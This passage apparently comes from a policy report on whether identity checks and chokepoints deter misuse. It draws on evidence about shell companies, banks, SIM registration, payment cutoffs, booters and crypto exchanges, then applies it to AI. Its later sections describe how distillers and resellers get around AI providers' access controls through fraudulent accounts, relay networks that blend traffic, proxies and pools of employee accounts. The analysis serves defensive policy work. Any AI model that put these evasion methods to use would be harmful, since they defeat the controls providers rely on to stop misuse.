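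Firms were less likely to reply to inquiries that hinted at corruption, but no less likely to offer an anonymous company. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that quoting the international rule had no significant effect overall, although Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens did respond to it. American firms took more notice of their own tax authority, perhaps because they cared more about who might enforce the rule than about what it required.

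The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Governments had tightened the rules since the first experiment, and Britain and the EU had promoted public registers of company owners. Offers without ID rose slightly, to 10 percent, and demands for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The two experiments used different lists of firms, so this is weak evidence that compliance got worse, but there is no sign that it improved. In the British register, Findley and colleagues found an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The registers may have done little because nobody had to prove what they entered.

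### Banks and risky customers

Banks are a fairer test than company agents of what an AI developer with a compliance department might manage, because company agents are often small and lightly regulated. In a second experiment, the same three political scientists registered 12 real companies and tried to open accounts for them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes how they approached 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries. Some of the companies came from Australia or New Zealand, and others from places that a bank's rules would class as risky, such as Papua New Guinea, Pakistan and the British Virgin Islands.

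Banks are supposed to give risky customers more scrutiny, but *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that they treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike. They also paid no attention to the amount of money on offer, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million. This counts against the idea that banks knowingly take on criminals out of greed, and the paper considers it more likely that staff follow a routine whoever the customer is. Banks refused more often when they saw signs of terrorism or a demand for secrecy, but those that carried on did not ask harder questions. About a third of the replies that asked for ID did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so an employee's passport might have been enough.

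Both experiments tested judgment at sign-up. They did not test whether a bank would spot a name on a sanctions list, which a computer can do well enough, or notice something odd six months later. An AI company is better placed to notice odd behavior because it can read what the customer asks for, whereas a bank that sees a $9,000 payment has to guess what it was for.

### How much criminal money do the rules catch?

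Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), finds that authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds each year, or 0.1 percent, while businesses spend more than $300 billion complying with anti-money-laundering rules. Other estimates are less extreme. Basel Institute on Governance's *Anti-money laundering* (2025) puts financial institutions' compliance spending at $206 billion in 2023, and Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* puts the share recovered at less than 5 percent.

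That range is wide, and estimates of the total amount of criminal money are close to guesswork. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (Levi, 2020) describes knowledge of where the money goes as very patchy. Some of it never needs laundering because criminals spend it on everyday expenses such as rent and groceries.

A bigger problem is that the recovery rate doesn't measure deterrence. If identity checks deterred every drug dealer from using banks, there would be nothing in the banks to seize, and the rate would be zero. Pol thinks the rules should be judged by whether they reduce serious crime, for which governments never set a measure. Officials also disagree about the goal. In *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, Ferwerda (2018) asked around the EU what the goal was, and the answers included fighting drug crime, confiscating assets, stopping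 tax evasion and complying with FATF's recommendations.

A better test is whether laundering has become more expensive. If identity checks worked, launderers would spend more to get past them and charge their clients more. Nazzari and Reuter's review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. The data are thin, so a modest effect could go unnoticed, but a large one ought to be visible after more than three decades.

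Part of the explanation is that the companies that check identities lose money when they refuse a customer. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) reports that regulators have fined virtually every large American and western European bank over money laundering, with no apparent harm to share prices. Levi puts the fines at $36 billion between 2008 and 2019, or about $3 billion a year. TD Bank alone faced more than $3 billion in penalties when it pleaded guilty in October 2024. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) adds that regulators also capped the bank's assets, which may worry a board more than a fine does. An AI company would have the same conflict of interest, since it would lose revenue by refusing a customer who runs up a large bill through a relay.

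### What a name on file is good for

The best-supported benefit is help for investigators. Nazzari and Reuter are scathing about the system as a whole but accept that it aids cases against criminal enterprises. Banks and casinos must report suspicious transactions. Global Anticorruption Blog summarises American findings that these reports often help in cases against drug traffickers and human smugglers by adding detail or supporting other evidence.

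Collecting more reports does not seem to produce more convictions, though. In *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) compared the number of reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with convictions over the following three years. They found no statistically significant link after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for the Europe-wide rise in both reports and convictions. Reports per person had risen by almost 240 percent on average. Without those adjustments, convictions rose with reports, but less than proportionately.

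These findings are compatible. Jensen and colleagues counted only convictions for money laundering, so a report that helped to convict a heroin dealer of dealing would not appear in their count. Records are also probably most useful when detectives already have a suspect and want to know what he has been doing. Thousands of vague reports do not help with that and can bury the good ones. Jensen and colleagues cite an economic model in which banks that fear fines for reporting too little report nearly everything. They also cite earlier research on the Netherlands, where reports fell and convictions rose.

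A verified AI account could help in the same way. If police seize a suspect's laptop, an AI company could tell them what he had asked its model, and a confirmed identity would make it harder for him to deny that the account was his. Verification would help less when police start from the crime, because malware, unlike a bank transfer, carries no record of the account involved. Even if police find the AI account, the person who showed a passport to open it may have since sold it.

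### Registered SIM cards

Opening an AI account is more like buying a prepaid SIM card than setting up a company in Panama. SIM cards are cheap, companies sell them in huge numbers, and nearly all the customers are harmless. Many countries require SIM buyers to show identification, mostly in the hope of helping the police and preventing terrorism.

GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, said in *Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Users* (2013) and again in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) that there is no evidence that SIM registration reduces crime. Operators have an interest in that conclusion, because they have to pay for the checks and lose customers who lack identity documents. ENACT, which studies organised crime in Africa and has no such interest, also saw no evidence in a 2020 article about Tanzania that registration reduced crime or helped law enforcement.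 This is a less encouraging result than the one from banking.

Mexico introduced mandatory SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an assessment found that it had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes in question. Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*, which quotes the trade body's account of the case, points out that a criminal can get somebody else to buy the card. In Tanzania, the law did not require operators to cancel a SIM card as soon as the state had certified its owner's death, so a criminal could also use a card registered to a dead person.

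The lack of evidence that SIM registration works does not show that it fails, because crime rises and falls for many reasons and a small effect would be hard to see in national figures. Prices are a more sensitive measure.

### The price of a fake account

Many online services try to keep out fake accounts by texting a code to the new user's phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want accounts in bulk. The price of a code is a rough measure of how much of an obstacle the check is to someone willing to pay, because it has to cover the vendor's cost of getting around the check. The price doesn't include the buyer's time and worry, which probably matter more to a casual user.

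Researchers at the University of Cambridge began publishing these prices in December 2025. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, their paper in *Science*, describes an index that covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A code cost $4.93 with a Japanese number, $3.24 with an Australian one, 26 cents with an American one, 10 cents with a British one and 8 cents with a Russian one.

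The Cambridge team attributes the high prices of fake accounts in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo-ID rules. If that is right, registration can make fake accounts more expensive even where nobody can detect an effect on crime. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the ID rules from that of SIM prices. A thousand accounts cost $100 in Britain and $4,930 in Japan, a difference that would matter to somebody who needs that many. But a single account in Japan still costs only about $5, which would hardly matter to somebody who wants just one for a harmful purpose.

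The advertised prices also understate the real cost, because some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for another. Without refunds, a ten-cent code that works a fifth of the time costs about 50 cents per verified account. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise cheap virtual numbers, but a number from a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. Platforms can therefore make a check more expensive to beat without asking honest users for anything more.

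The vendors save money by reusing SIM cards, since one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Similarly, one willing person could use the same passport to verify accounts with every AI developer. OpenAI's 90-day limit on reusing an ID would not prevent this, because it covers only OpenAI accounts.

A text-message check is much easier to pass than one that requires a passport and a live selfie, so these prices are best read as a minimum for what a verified AI account would cost. How much more it would cost depends on what people charge to show their own face and on whether AI-generated documents and faces can pass a remote check. If the generated images pass reliably, a vendor no longer needs a willing person for each account, and the price could fall towards the cost of making the images.

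### Why the laxest provider sets the price

The Cambridge index shows how buyers can avoid strict identity checks by choosing where to be checked. A Facebook account opened with a Russian number can post about an American election, and most readers will not notice. A buyer who wants to influence Americans can therefore pay the Russian price, and Japan's strict rules do not protect people in other countries. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the phone number, so a campaign aimed at one country needs that country's numbers and has to pay the local price. In the month before national elections, prices rose by an average of 15 percent on WhatsApp and 12 percent on Telegram. The index shows no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

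A buyer weighs the money and effort needed to get in at each provider and picks the one that requires the least overall and will do the job. If beating the check costs $200 at nine providers and 50 cents at a tenth, the going price is 50 cents, and making the nine stricter does not change it. Russia recently banned account registrations by third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian phone numbers. Vendors operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

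The shell-company results show that a small share of lax firms is enough to let customers avoid identity checks. Of all approaches, 8.7 percent led to an offer without ID. If each email is an independent try, a customer who writes to ten firms has about a 60 percent chance of at least one such offer, and a customer who writes to 25 has a 90 percent chance. If half of the lax firms began requiring ID, the average search would lengthen from about 11 emails to 23, which a customer could still send in an afternoon.

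AI differs from company formation in two ways that should make identity checks work better. A shell company from Delaware is about as useful as one from Cyprus, but AI models vary a great deal, so a lax provider with a weak model lets people avoid checks only for what that model can do. Only a few companies develop the strongest models, which makes it realistic to get all of them to check their customers' identities.

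The number of sellers matters more than the number of developers, though, and it is larger because cloud companies and resellers sell the same models. A buyer who wants a particular model will look for the seller with the easiest check. If the developer demands a passport but a cloud reseller accepts a credit card, the buyer needs only a credit card to use the model.

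## Which chokepoints have kept working?

Cutting off payments has disrupted illicit online trades for longer than seizing their websites. A seller can usually replace a web address within hours, but finding a new bank can take weeks, and many customers won't follow a seller to an unfamiliar way of paying. The best-measured case is PayPal's action against one large booter, whose income was still about half its peak almost a year later. But booters as a whole survived by moving to cryptocurrency.

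Four tests help to tell a lasting chokepoint from a brief nuisance:

1. How few substitutes does the service have?
2. How long does a replacement take?
3. Does the company that runs the service have a lawful business to lose if it helps criminals?
4. Could anyone still measure the effect a year later?

Substitutes, delay and a lawful business are reasons to expect a chokepoint to have a lasting effect. Only measurement can show whether it did, and few researchers kept measuring for a year.

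### Card payments

In the early 2010s, much spam email advertised cheap Viagra, replica watches and pirated software. The spammers worked on commission for businesses that ran the online shops and took the payments. To accept Visa, such a business needed an account at a bank that would take on a high-risk merchant. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) reports that in the team's earlier test purchases, three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam.

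Losing one of these accounts was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. If a bank closed an account after a complaint, the seller would probably forfeit that money, often more than $1 million, and then spend weeks looking for another bank.

Brand owners began to exploit this in November 2011. An investigator would buy something from a shop and use the payment record to identify the shop's bank. The brand owner then complained to the card network, which told the bank to act or face fines. McCoy and colleagues tracked 40 sales businesses over two years by placing 429 successful orders, and obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint went out of use within 30 days.

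The table shows the result of the team's next attempt to buy from a business after one of the business's accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
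| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks. They did not make medicine sellers any more likely to stop selling. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, but that result is based on six accounts.

The better evidence on software comes from the sellers. One business told its advertisers in late November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member soon wrote that every such business had closed. McCoy and colleagues think the campaign succeeded because one software company pursued all the sellers and complained about each new account they opened. A bank would gain little from a customer whose account was certain to attract a complaint. Two sellers survived by dropping that company's products. Only a brand's owner could complain about fakes of its products, and the other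 owners had not organised.

Medicine sellers had a larger and more profitable business, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Many began to pass off their pills as groceries or cosmetics. The share of medicine sellers' card payments that carried the wrong business category rose from about 10 percent when the study began in 2010 to around 70 percent in its last two months.

Some of these sellers also started asking new customers for a scan of a driving licence, mainly to keep investigators out. An advertiser for one of them complained that only about 10 percent of orders were now going through, so most of the customers seem to have left. This is one person's account, and sending a licence to an illegal pharmacy is more alarming than sending it to an AI company, but evidence of what happens when an illicit service checks identities is rare.

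The study's data end less than a year after the complaints began, so they cannot show a lasting effect. Later evidence suggests that medicine sellers adapted. In a talk, McCoy (2016) described payment processors that screened out test purchases and shared blacklists of suspected investigators. EFF, a digital-rights group, notes that rogue pharmacies can still take cards by lying about their business, while the card companies refuse regulated ones, such as members of a Canadian pharmacy association. The book chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* warns that Visa, MasterCard and PayPal are hard to replace, so their mistakes can cut off a lawful site's income as easily as an unlawful one's.

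### PayPal and a booter

PayPal acted against booters after researchers posed as customers of nearly two dozen of them and reported the accounts that took the money. One was vDOS, perhaps the most successful booter of its time, which earned more than $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks over two years. A hacker later leaked its records, and *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, uses them to study PayPal's action.

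KrebsOnSecurity (2017) quotes the main results. vDOS's revenue peaked at over $42,000 in the month before PayPal intervened. In August 2015, PayPal income fell $12,458 below its average for the previous five months, while Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, replacing only about half of the loss. The owners tried other card processors, but most of these arrangements were short-lived, probably because the processors found out what vDOS was selling. Income through these processors dropped from $18,167 in September to $1,700 the following June. By July 2016, vDOS accepted only Bitcoin, and in its last full month of records it earned just over $20,000.

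Attacks also fell, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. The records are incomplete and probably miss the busiest months, so the true fall may have been larger.

vDOS already accepted Bitcoin as an alternative to PayPal, but *Undermining Cybercrime*, by Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, found that customers who had paid by regulated methods were unlikely to switch. A teenager with a PayPal account in 2015, for example, may never have bought a bitcoin. A count of substitutes should therefore include only those that customers will use.

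This is the strongest result of its kind, but comparing the last month with the best month exaggerates the decline, since revenue might have fallen from its peak anyway. The records also don't show whether the lost customers gave up or switched to another booter. PayPal was pursuing other booters too, which would have made switching harder.

The effect on the wider trade did not last. Vu and colleagues report that booters moved from cards to cryptocurrency as a result of such actions, and about a hundred were operating by late 2022. Payment companies such as PayPal may therefore lose power over an illicit trade each time they act against it, because the sellers who survive are those who can do without them.

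### Where cryptocurrency becomes cash

A seller paid in cryptocurrency usually has to change some of it into ordinary money. Exchanges do this, and they need bank accounts of their own, so they might serve as a chokepoint, as banks did for spam. Much depends on whether the exchange cares about its standing abroad.

US sanctions did not stop Garantex, a Russian exchange. The Treasury imposed them in April 2022, the day authorities announced the closure of Hydra, the dominant Russian-language darknet market. Garantex kept operating for almost three years, until an international police operation seized its web addresses in March 2025. A successor called Grinex was trading within weeks. The Treasury sanctioned Grinex that August and said Garantex employees had created it.

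The next target was A7A5, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency whose price follows that of ordinary money, in this case the rouble. The Russian company A7 launched it in Kyrgyzstan in January 2025 to help Russian businesses pay foreigners despite sanctions. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), more than $100 billion passed through it in its first year. After the United States and the European Union put sanctions on cryptocurrency exchanges, trading in A7A5 fell by 96 percent.

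That is a much larger fall than any police closure has caused in the drug trade. But the 96 percent covers only one coin, and the businesses that used it still have foreign suppliers to pay, so some have presumably found another way to pay them. The fall was still recent news in July 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will last a year.

Global exchanges have responded differently from Garantex. In October 2026, KuCoin stopped serving users in Russia and Belarus, and The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026) reports that it was the third major exchange to announce such restrictions that month. The most likely explanation is that a global exchange has licences, banking partners and millions of other customers to protect. If so, pressure works best on exchanges that are mostly lawful and tends to drive criminals towards those that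 are not. This still helps, because an exchange with few lawful customers is easier to watch and has less cash to pay out.

Mixing services are a weaker chokepoint. They pool coins from many people and pay out different ones, which makes the money harder to trace. Some are businesses with servers that police can seize. Others, such as Tornado Cash, are programs that run automatically on a blockchain, so nobody can be ordered to turn a customer away. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled against the Treasury. The sanctions could deter lawful users and exchanges, but the program kept running throughout.

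Of all these actions, Hydra's closure may have had the longest-lasting effect, since darknet markets' total revenue had still not recovered by 2025.

### Hosts and web addresses

Every illicit website also needs a server. Some companies, known as bulletproof hosts, rent servers to customers whom ordinary hosts would throw out, and ignore complaints about abuse. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such hosts are rare and expensive, using the internal records of one of them, MaxiDed, which Dutch and Thai police had seized in May 2018.

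MaxiDed owned hardly any of the servers it sold. It ran a marketplace where 14 merchants offered servers belonging to legitimate hosting companies, and it took 20 percent of each sale. Customers didn't know the merchants existed. The servers came from 394 companies, most of which presumably didn't know what was on them. Allowing abuse raised the typical price by only about 40 to 54 percent.

Closing individual servers did little harm to customers. Depending on the type of abuse, the legitimate hosts shut down 15 to 23 percent of the servers early. Customers paid in advance and got no refund, but they limited their losses by renting for short periods. Those in the riskiest category typically paid for a month at a time and lost about six prepaid days when a server closed early.

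Noroozian and colleagues found few chokepoints. Fifteen of the 394 suppliers provided more than half of the servers that permitted abuse, but the merchants could have moved to other suppliers. Two merchants made 94 percent of the sales of these servers. Arresting them might have crippled the business, but nobody could have identified them without its internal records.

MaxiDed's finances look more vulnerable. Over seven years it made about $280,000 before paying for staff and offices, and it lost money in both 2017 and 2018, so a small rise in costs might have made the business unworkable. But about $399,000 of its costs went to servers that the owners used for their own file-sharing site, which made a profit of roughly $4.4 million. The owners may well have kept running MaxiDed at a loss to get cheap servers.

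The records stop at the seizure, so they do not show where the customers went. A new marketplace could have rented what it needed from hundreds of lawful hosts.

Seizing machines is probably more disruptive than cancelling rentals. NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* describes the Dutch seizure of about 800 servers from a host that had changed its name. Investigators could tell from how the machines communicated that they were the same ones as before. Replacing 800 servers takes far more money and time than changing a company name. The account does not measure how the seizure affected attacks.

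Web addresses are the weakest chokepoint by every measure. Hundreds of registrars sell them, and McCoy and colleagues estimate that replacing one takes minutes and costs a few dollars. Many booters were back online within a day or two of having their addresses seized.

### What an arrest adds

Closing a website leaves its owner free to open another, and many booter owners have done so more than once. An arrest can remove the person who would rebuild the service. PayPal's action halved the income of the booter vDOS over a year but didn't close it. Israeli police then arrested two 18-year-olds on suspicion of running it, and KrebsOnSecurity was still referring to its "demise" nine months later.

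But the customers remain, and Vu and colleagues consider individual arrests generally ineffective in markets like this because they help competitors. HollandOnline's rivals, for instance, seem to have picked up much of his business after his arrest. Arrests should therefore be more effective when the person is hard to replace, as MaxiDed's two leading merchants might have been. Noroozian and colleagues cite earlier research on darknet markets suggesting that pursuing important sellers may achieve more than closing the market they use.

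When police arrest the owner and seize the servers together, they may also get evidence of who supplied the business and who bought from it, which seizing a web address would not give them. Fear of arrest raises costs for everyone still in the trade. MaxiDed advertised openly on the ordinary web. An owner who expected to go to prison would have had to hide, which is expensive and drives away customers.

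Investigators often find these people through the records of lawful companies. Vu and colleagues mention a booter operator whose account at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, led to his arrest in 2018. The account was linked to his Google account. A KYC file on whoever opened a relay's accounts might help investigators in the same way, even if the check had not stopped that person from opening them.

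### Ranking the cases

This ranking depends mostly on how long a measured effect lasted and how clearly the action caused it, and then on how slow replacement was. The order is a judgement, particularly in the middle, because researchers measured different things in different trades.

| Rank and case | Substitutes | Time to replace | Lawful business to lose? | Effect a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
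| 1. PayPal accounts, vDOS | Few that customers would use | Not fully replaced in almost a year | Yes | Income about half its peak after almost a year; the wider trade adapted |
| 2. Card accounts, pirated software | Few willing banks | Weeks, or never | Yes | Unknown; most sellers had closed within months |
| 3. Hydra | Few of similar size | More than a year | No | Total revenue still lower after three years, perhaps for other reasons |
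| 4. Card accounts, medicines | Few willing banks, but sellers could misdescribe their business | Weeks | Yes | Sellers still took cards years later |
| 5. Garantex and A7A5 | Other exchanges and coins | Weeks for Garantex; unknown for A7A5 | Little outside Russia | Garantex's successor was operating; too early for A7A5 |
| 6. Arrests of operators | Many rivals | Customers can switch at once | No | vDOS stayed closed for at least nine months; the trade continued |
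| 7. Bulletproof hosting, MaxiDed | 394 suppliers | Probably days | Suppliers yes, MaxiDed little | Not measured |
| 8. Automated mixers | Other mixers | No need, as the program keeps running | No operator | The program outlasted the sanctions |
| 9. Web addresses, booters | Hundreds of registrars | Hours | Yes | None; attacks recovered in about six weeks |

It helps if the company at a chokepoint has a lawful business to lose, but that is clearly not enough. Registrars are lawful companies that often cooperate with police, but this makes little difference because a booter can buy another domain the same afternoon. Banks mattered more because there were few of them and each took weeks to replace.

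### Who holds these positions in AI?

Nobody has yet measured a chokepoint in AI long enough to apply all four tests, so what follows is inference from the other trades.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews research on online crime and repeatedly finds that accounts and servers are cheap and easy to multiply, while ways of collecting the money are scarce and slow to replace. The comparison with AI misuse is imperfect because a person who misuses an AI model may have no money to collect. They pay a few dollars for an answer, and if they plan a crime that earns money, they will collect it somewhere else. The relay that sold them access does have to collect payments, so payment controls should affect relays much more than their customers.

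**Makers of advanced chips** look strongest on the first two tests. Only a handful of companies can design or manufacture the best AI chips, a newcomer would need years to catch up, and the existing companies have enormous lawful businesses. But a chip maker has little control over a chip after selling it, and someone misusing a model needs only a few hours on chips that another company already owns. Chip controls are therefore better suited to slowing the building of large data centres than to stopping individual misuse.

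**Large cloud companies** are few, and they have a lot to lose by defying a government. They would be a good chokepoint for models available only from the developer or a major cloud, if all of them applied equally strict checks. Many more companies rent out GPUs, and a reseller can easily spread its customers among lawful suppliers, as MaxiDed did with 394 hosts.

**Payment processors** could hurt relays by refusing to handle their card payments. A relay that lost card payments might keep its committed customers by switching to cryptocurrency, but the vDOS records suggest it would lose many casual ones. It could also describe itself as a software company, which would be harder to disprove than a claim that Viagra sales are grocery sales. And many relay customers live in countries that the AI companies do not serve. If they pay through local apps, the apps' owners may see no reason to help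 an American developer enforce its terms.

**Model developers** are probably the best chokepoint for the strongest models. There are only a few of them, and a relay that promises a particular model can get it only from its developer or from a cloud company that sells it. How long this lasts depends on how soon a model without such controls can do the same job. Developers have large lawful businesses to lose but, like the banks, they are reluctant to turn away profitable customers.

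AI accounts are a weaker chokepoint than merchant accounts at banks because they are much easier to replace. An identity check would help a little, because each new account would need another willing person. A deposit might help more. The developer could require new customers who want to send large volumes of requests to leave some money with it for six months, and keep the money of any relay it caught reselling. Banks' holdbacks had this effect on spam merchants. Honest start-ups would have to pay the deposit too, so it would have to be small or apply only to unusually heavy use.

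A developer could also copy the brand owners' test purchases. An employee would buy access from a relay, send it a distinctive question and see which account the question arrived through. This would cost a few dollars, and unlike a brand owner, the developer could close the account without persuading a bank. The software campaign suggests that the developer would have to keep doing this for every relay it could find, since occasional closures would only add to a relay's costs.

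Relays would probably respond as the pharmacies did, by screening their customers. That would make test purchases harder, but it would also drive customers away, because someone who joined a relay to avoid showing a passport to an AI company is unlikely to want to show it to the relay.

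## What happened when AI companies restricted who could use their models?

When AI companies refuse customers, many of those customers go to resellers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, yet relays sell access to both companies' models there, and Anthropic's account closures have not ended these sales. The move to resellers is well documented, but nobody has measured how many people gave up instead, so any estimate of deterrence is mostly a guess. The evidence also comes largely from bans on whole countries, which are cruder than identity checks.

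### The fraudulent accounts at Anthropic

The best-documented case involves distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that many developers do this legitimately, such as to make a smaller version of their own model. The leading AI companies forbid customers from using distillation to build a competitor. Copying a rival's model this way takes an enormous number of requests, so a company that tries it needs many accounts.

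According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax held over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000.

The developers reached Claude through relay networks. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make the copying harder to spot. These networks spread their traffic across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that sell Claude. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

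Anthropic detected the campaigns by watching how the accounts behaved. A typical request asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless by itself. But tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, some of which shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Although the accounts were fraudulent, Anthropic could tell who was behind them because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

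Monitoring would probably work less well against other kinds of misuse than it did here. Distillation takes a huge number of similar requests, while someone who wants help with one piece of ransomware might send a dozen.

Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has not reported what difference this made. In September, American security agencies said Moonshot had taken a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a later model, so the tighter checks evidently did not keep Moonshot out. The checks may still have reduced the copying or made it more expensive, but nobody can tell without monthly figures.

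These companies are among the most committed users. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A business that organised would probably treat an identity check as one more expense. Anthropic's account is one side of a dispute, and the company argues that its findings support the chip export controls it already favoured, but only Anthropic could see the traffic.

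### What the security agencies recommended

The US government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios at the White House issued a warning, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a technical advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named, and accuses all six of taking billions of tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure text, from American models since at least late 2024.

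The agencies recommend three immediate actions: detect suspicious accounts and behaviour, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share information between companies. None of these is an identity check at sign-up. The warning signs that CyberInsider lists from the advisory are also about behaviour, such as a consumer subscription with the traffic of a large business, a new account that immediately hits its limits, round-the-clock activity, and one account used from many network addresses.

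SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and mention access controls among the standard defences. Registration details can link accounts even when they are false. If forty accounts give the same invented address, the company learns that they belong together but not who owns them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends stronger account verification, but as its own advice rather than the agencies'.

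The agencies had some reason not to rely on passport checks. SecureWorld says they singled out StepFun for spreading its requests over a pool of employees' accounts. A company with hundreds of employees could pass identity checks using their real faces and documents, though it would have trouble with a rule on where they live.

Secretly altering answers would hurt honest customers who were flagged by mistake. eSecurity Planet says heavy business use can produce some of the same signals as copying, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every mistake would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. An identity check might be fairer. If a company asked the holder of a suspicious account to verify their identity before it degraded the answers, an honest customer would at least find out that something was wrong.

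Some of the advisory's details look unreliable. It dates DeepSeek's copying of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. SecureWorld notes that the agencies give no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as baseless and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. However, Anthropic had described much the same methods seven months earlier, so the agencies are not the only source for the general account.

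### Eighty thousand relays

Team Cymru, a security company that studies internet traffic, has published the best count of relays. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that the company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning and later more than 80,000. Some of the increase may come from a longer search rather than growth in the trade.

The first 10,867 relays were on 457 networks. No hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so if the largest one removed its relays, almost nine-tenths would still be running. Nearly all the relays used one of two free programs, so people can start a relay without writing any software. Team Cymru gave the relays' addresses to the AI companies, which could block them, but a relay's operator can rent a new address as easily as a booter's operator can buy a new domain.

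Many relays seem to be small. Team Cymru looked closely at 304 relays hosted in the United States and found that just over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them. That is about 13 addresses per relay, though several people can share an address. Because a relay is a server rather than a business, one seller may run dozens of them. Some relays may serve only a group of friends or colleagues.

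Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic, uploading 81 gigabytes and receiving 1.4 gigabytes. Team Cymru considers this consistent with large-scale automated use, though it could not read the requests. Coding tools may explain this pattern better than distillation, because they often send a model long stretches of code and get back a few changed lines, while a company copying a model through distillation wants long answers.

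Resellers operate openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of the building's roughly 30 tenants sold access to American models. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes sellers who advertise on public websites, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and pass requests on through accounts registered abroad. The public page of one of the two free relay programs lists 26 commercial sponsors, 15 of which sell access to AI models through relays.

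These sellers have little need for an anonymity network. Drug dealers use Tor to hide from the police, but nobody seems to be looking very hard for a reseller of Claude in Beijing. The relay does have to hide its customers' location from the AI company, but it can do that with ordinary commercial tools such as residential proxies, which seven of the 26 sponsors sell. If police began to pursue the sellers, some might move to the darknet, but they would probably lose many of the customers who now find them through a web search.

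### Do customers get the model they paid for?

*Real Money, Fake Models*, a study by researchers at the CISPA research centre in Germany and the University of Waterloo, started with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. The researchers found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and in 21 of them the code pointed to an unofficial service. By searching for other code that used the same services, they found a total of 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them. Journals or conferences had accepted 116 of these papers after peer review.

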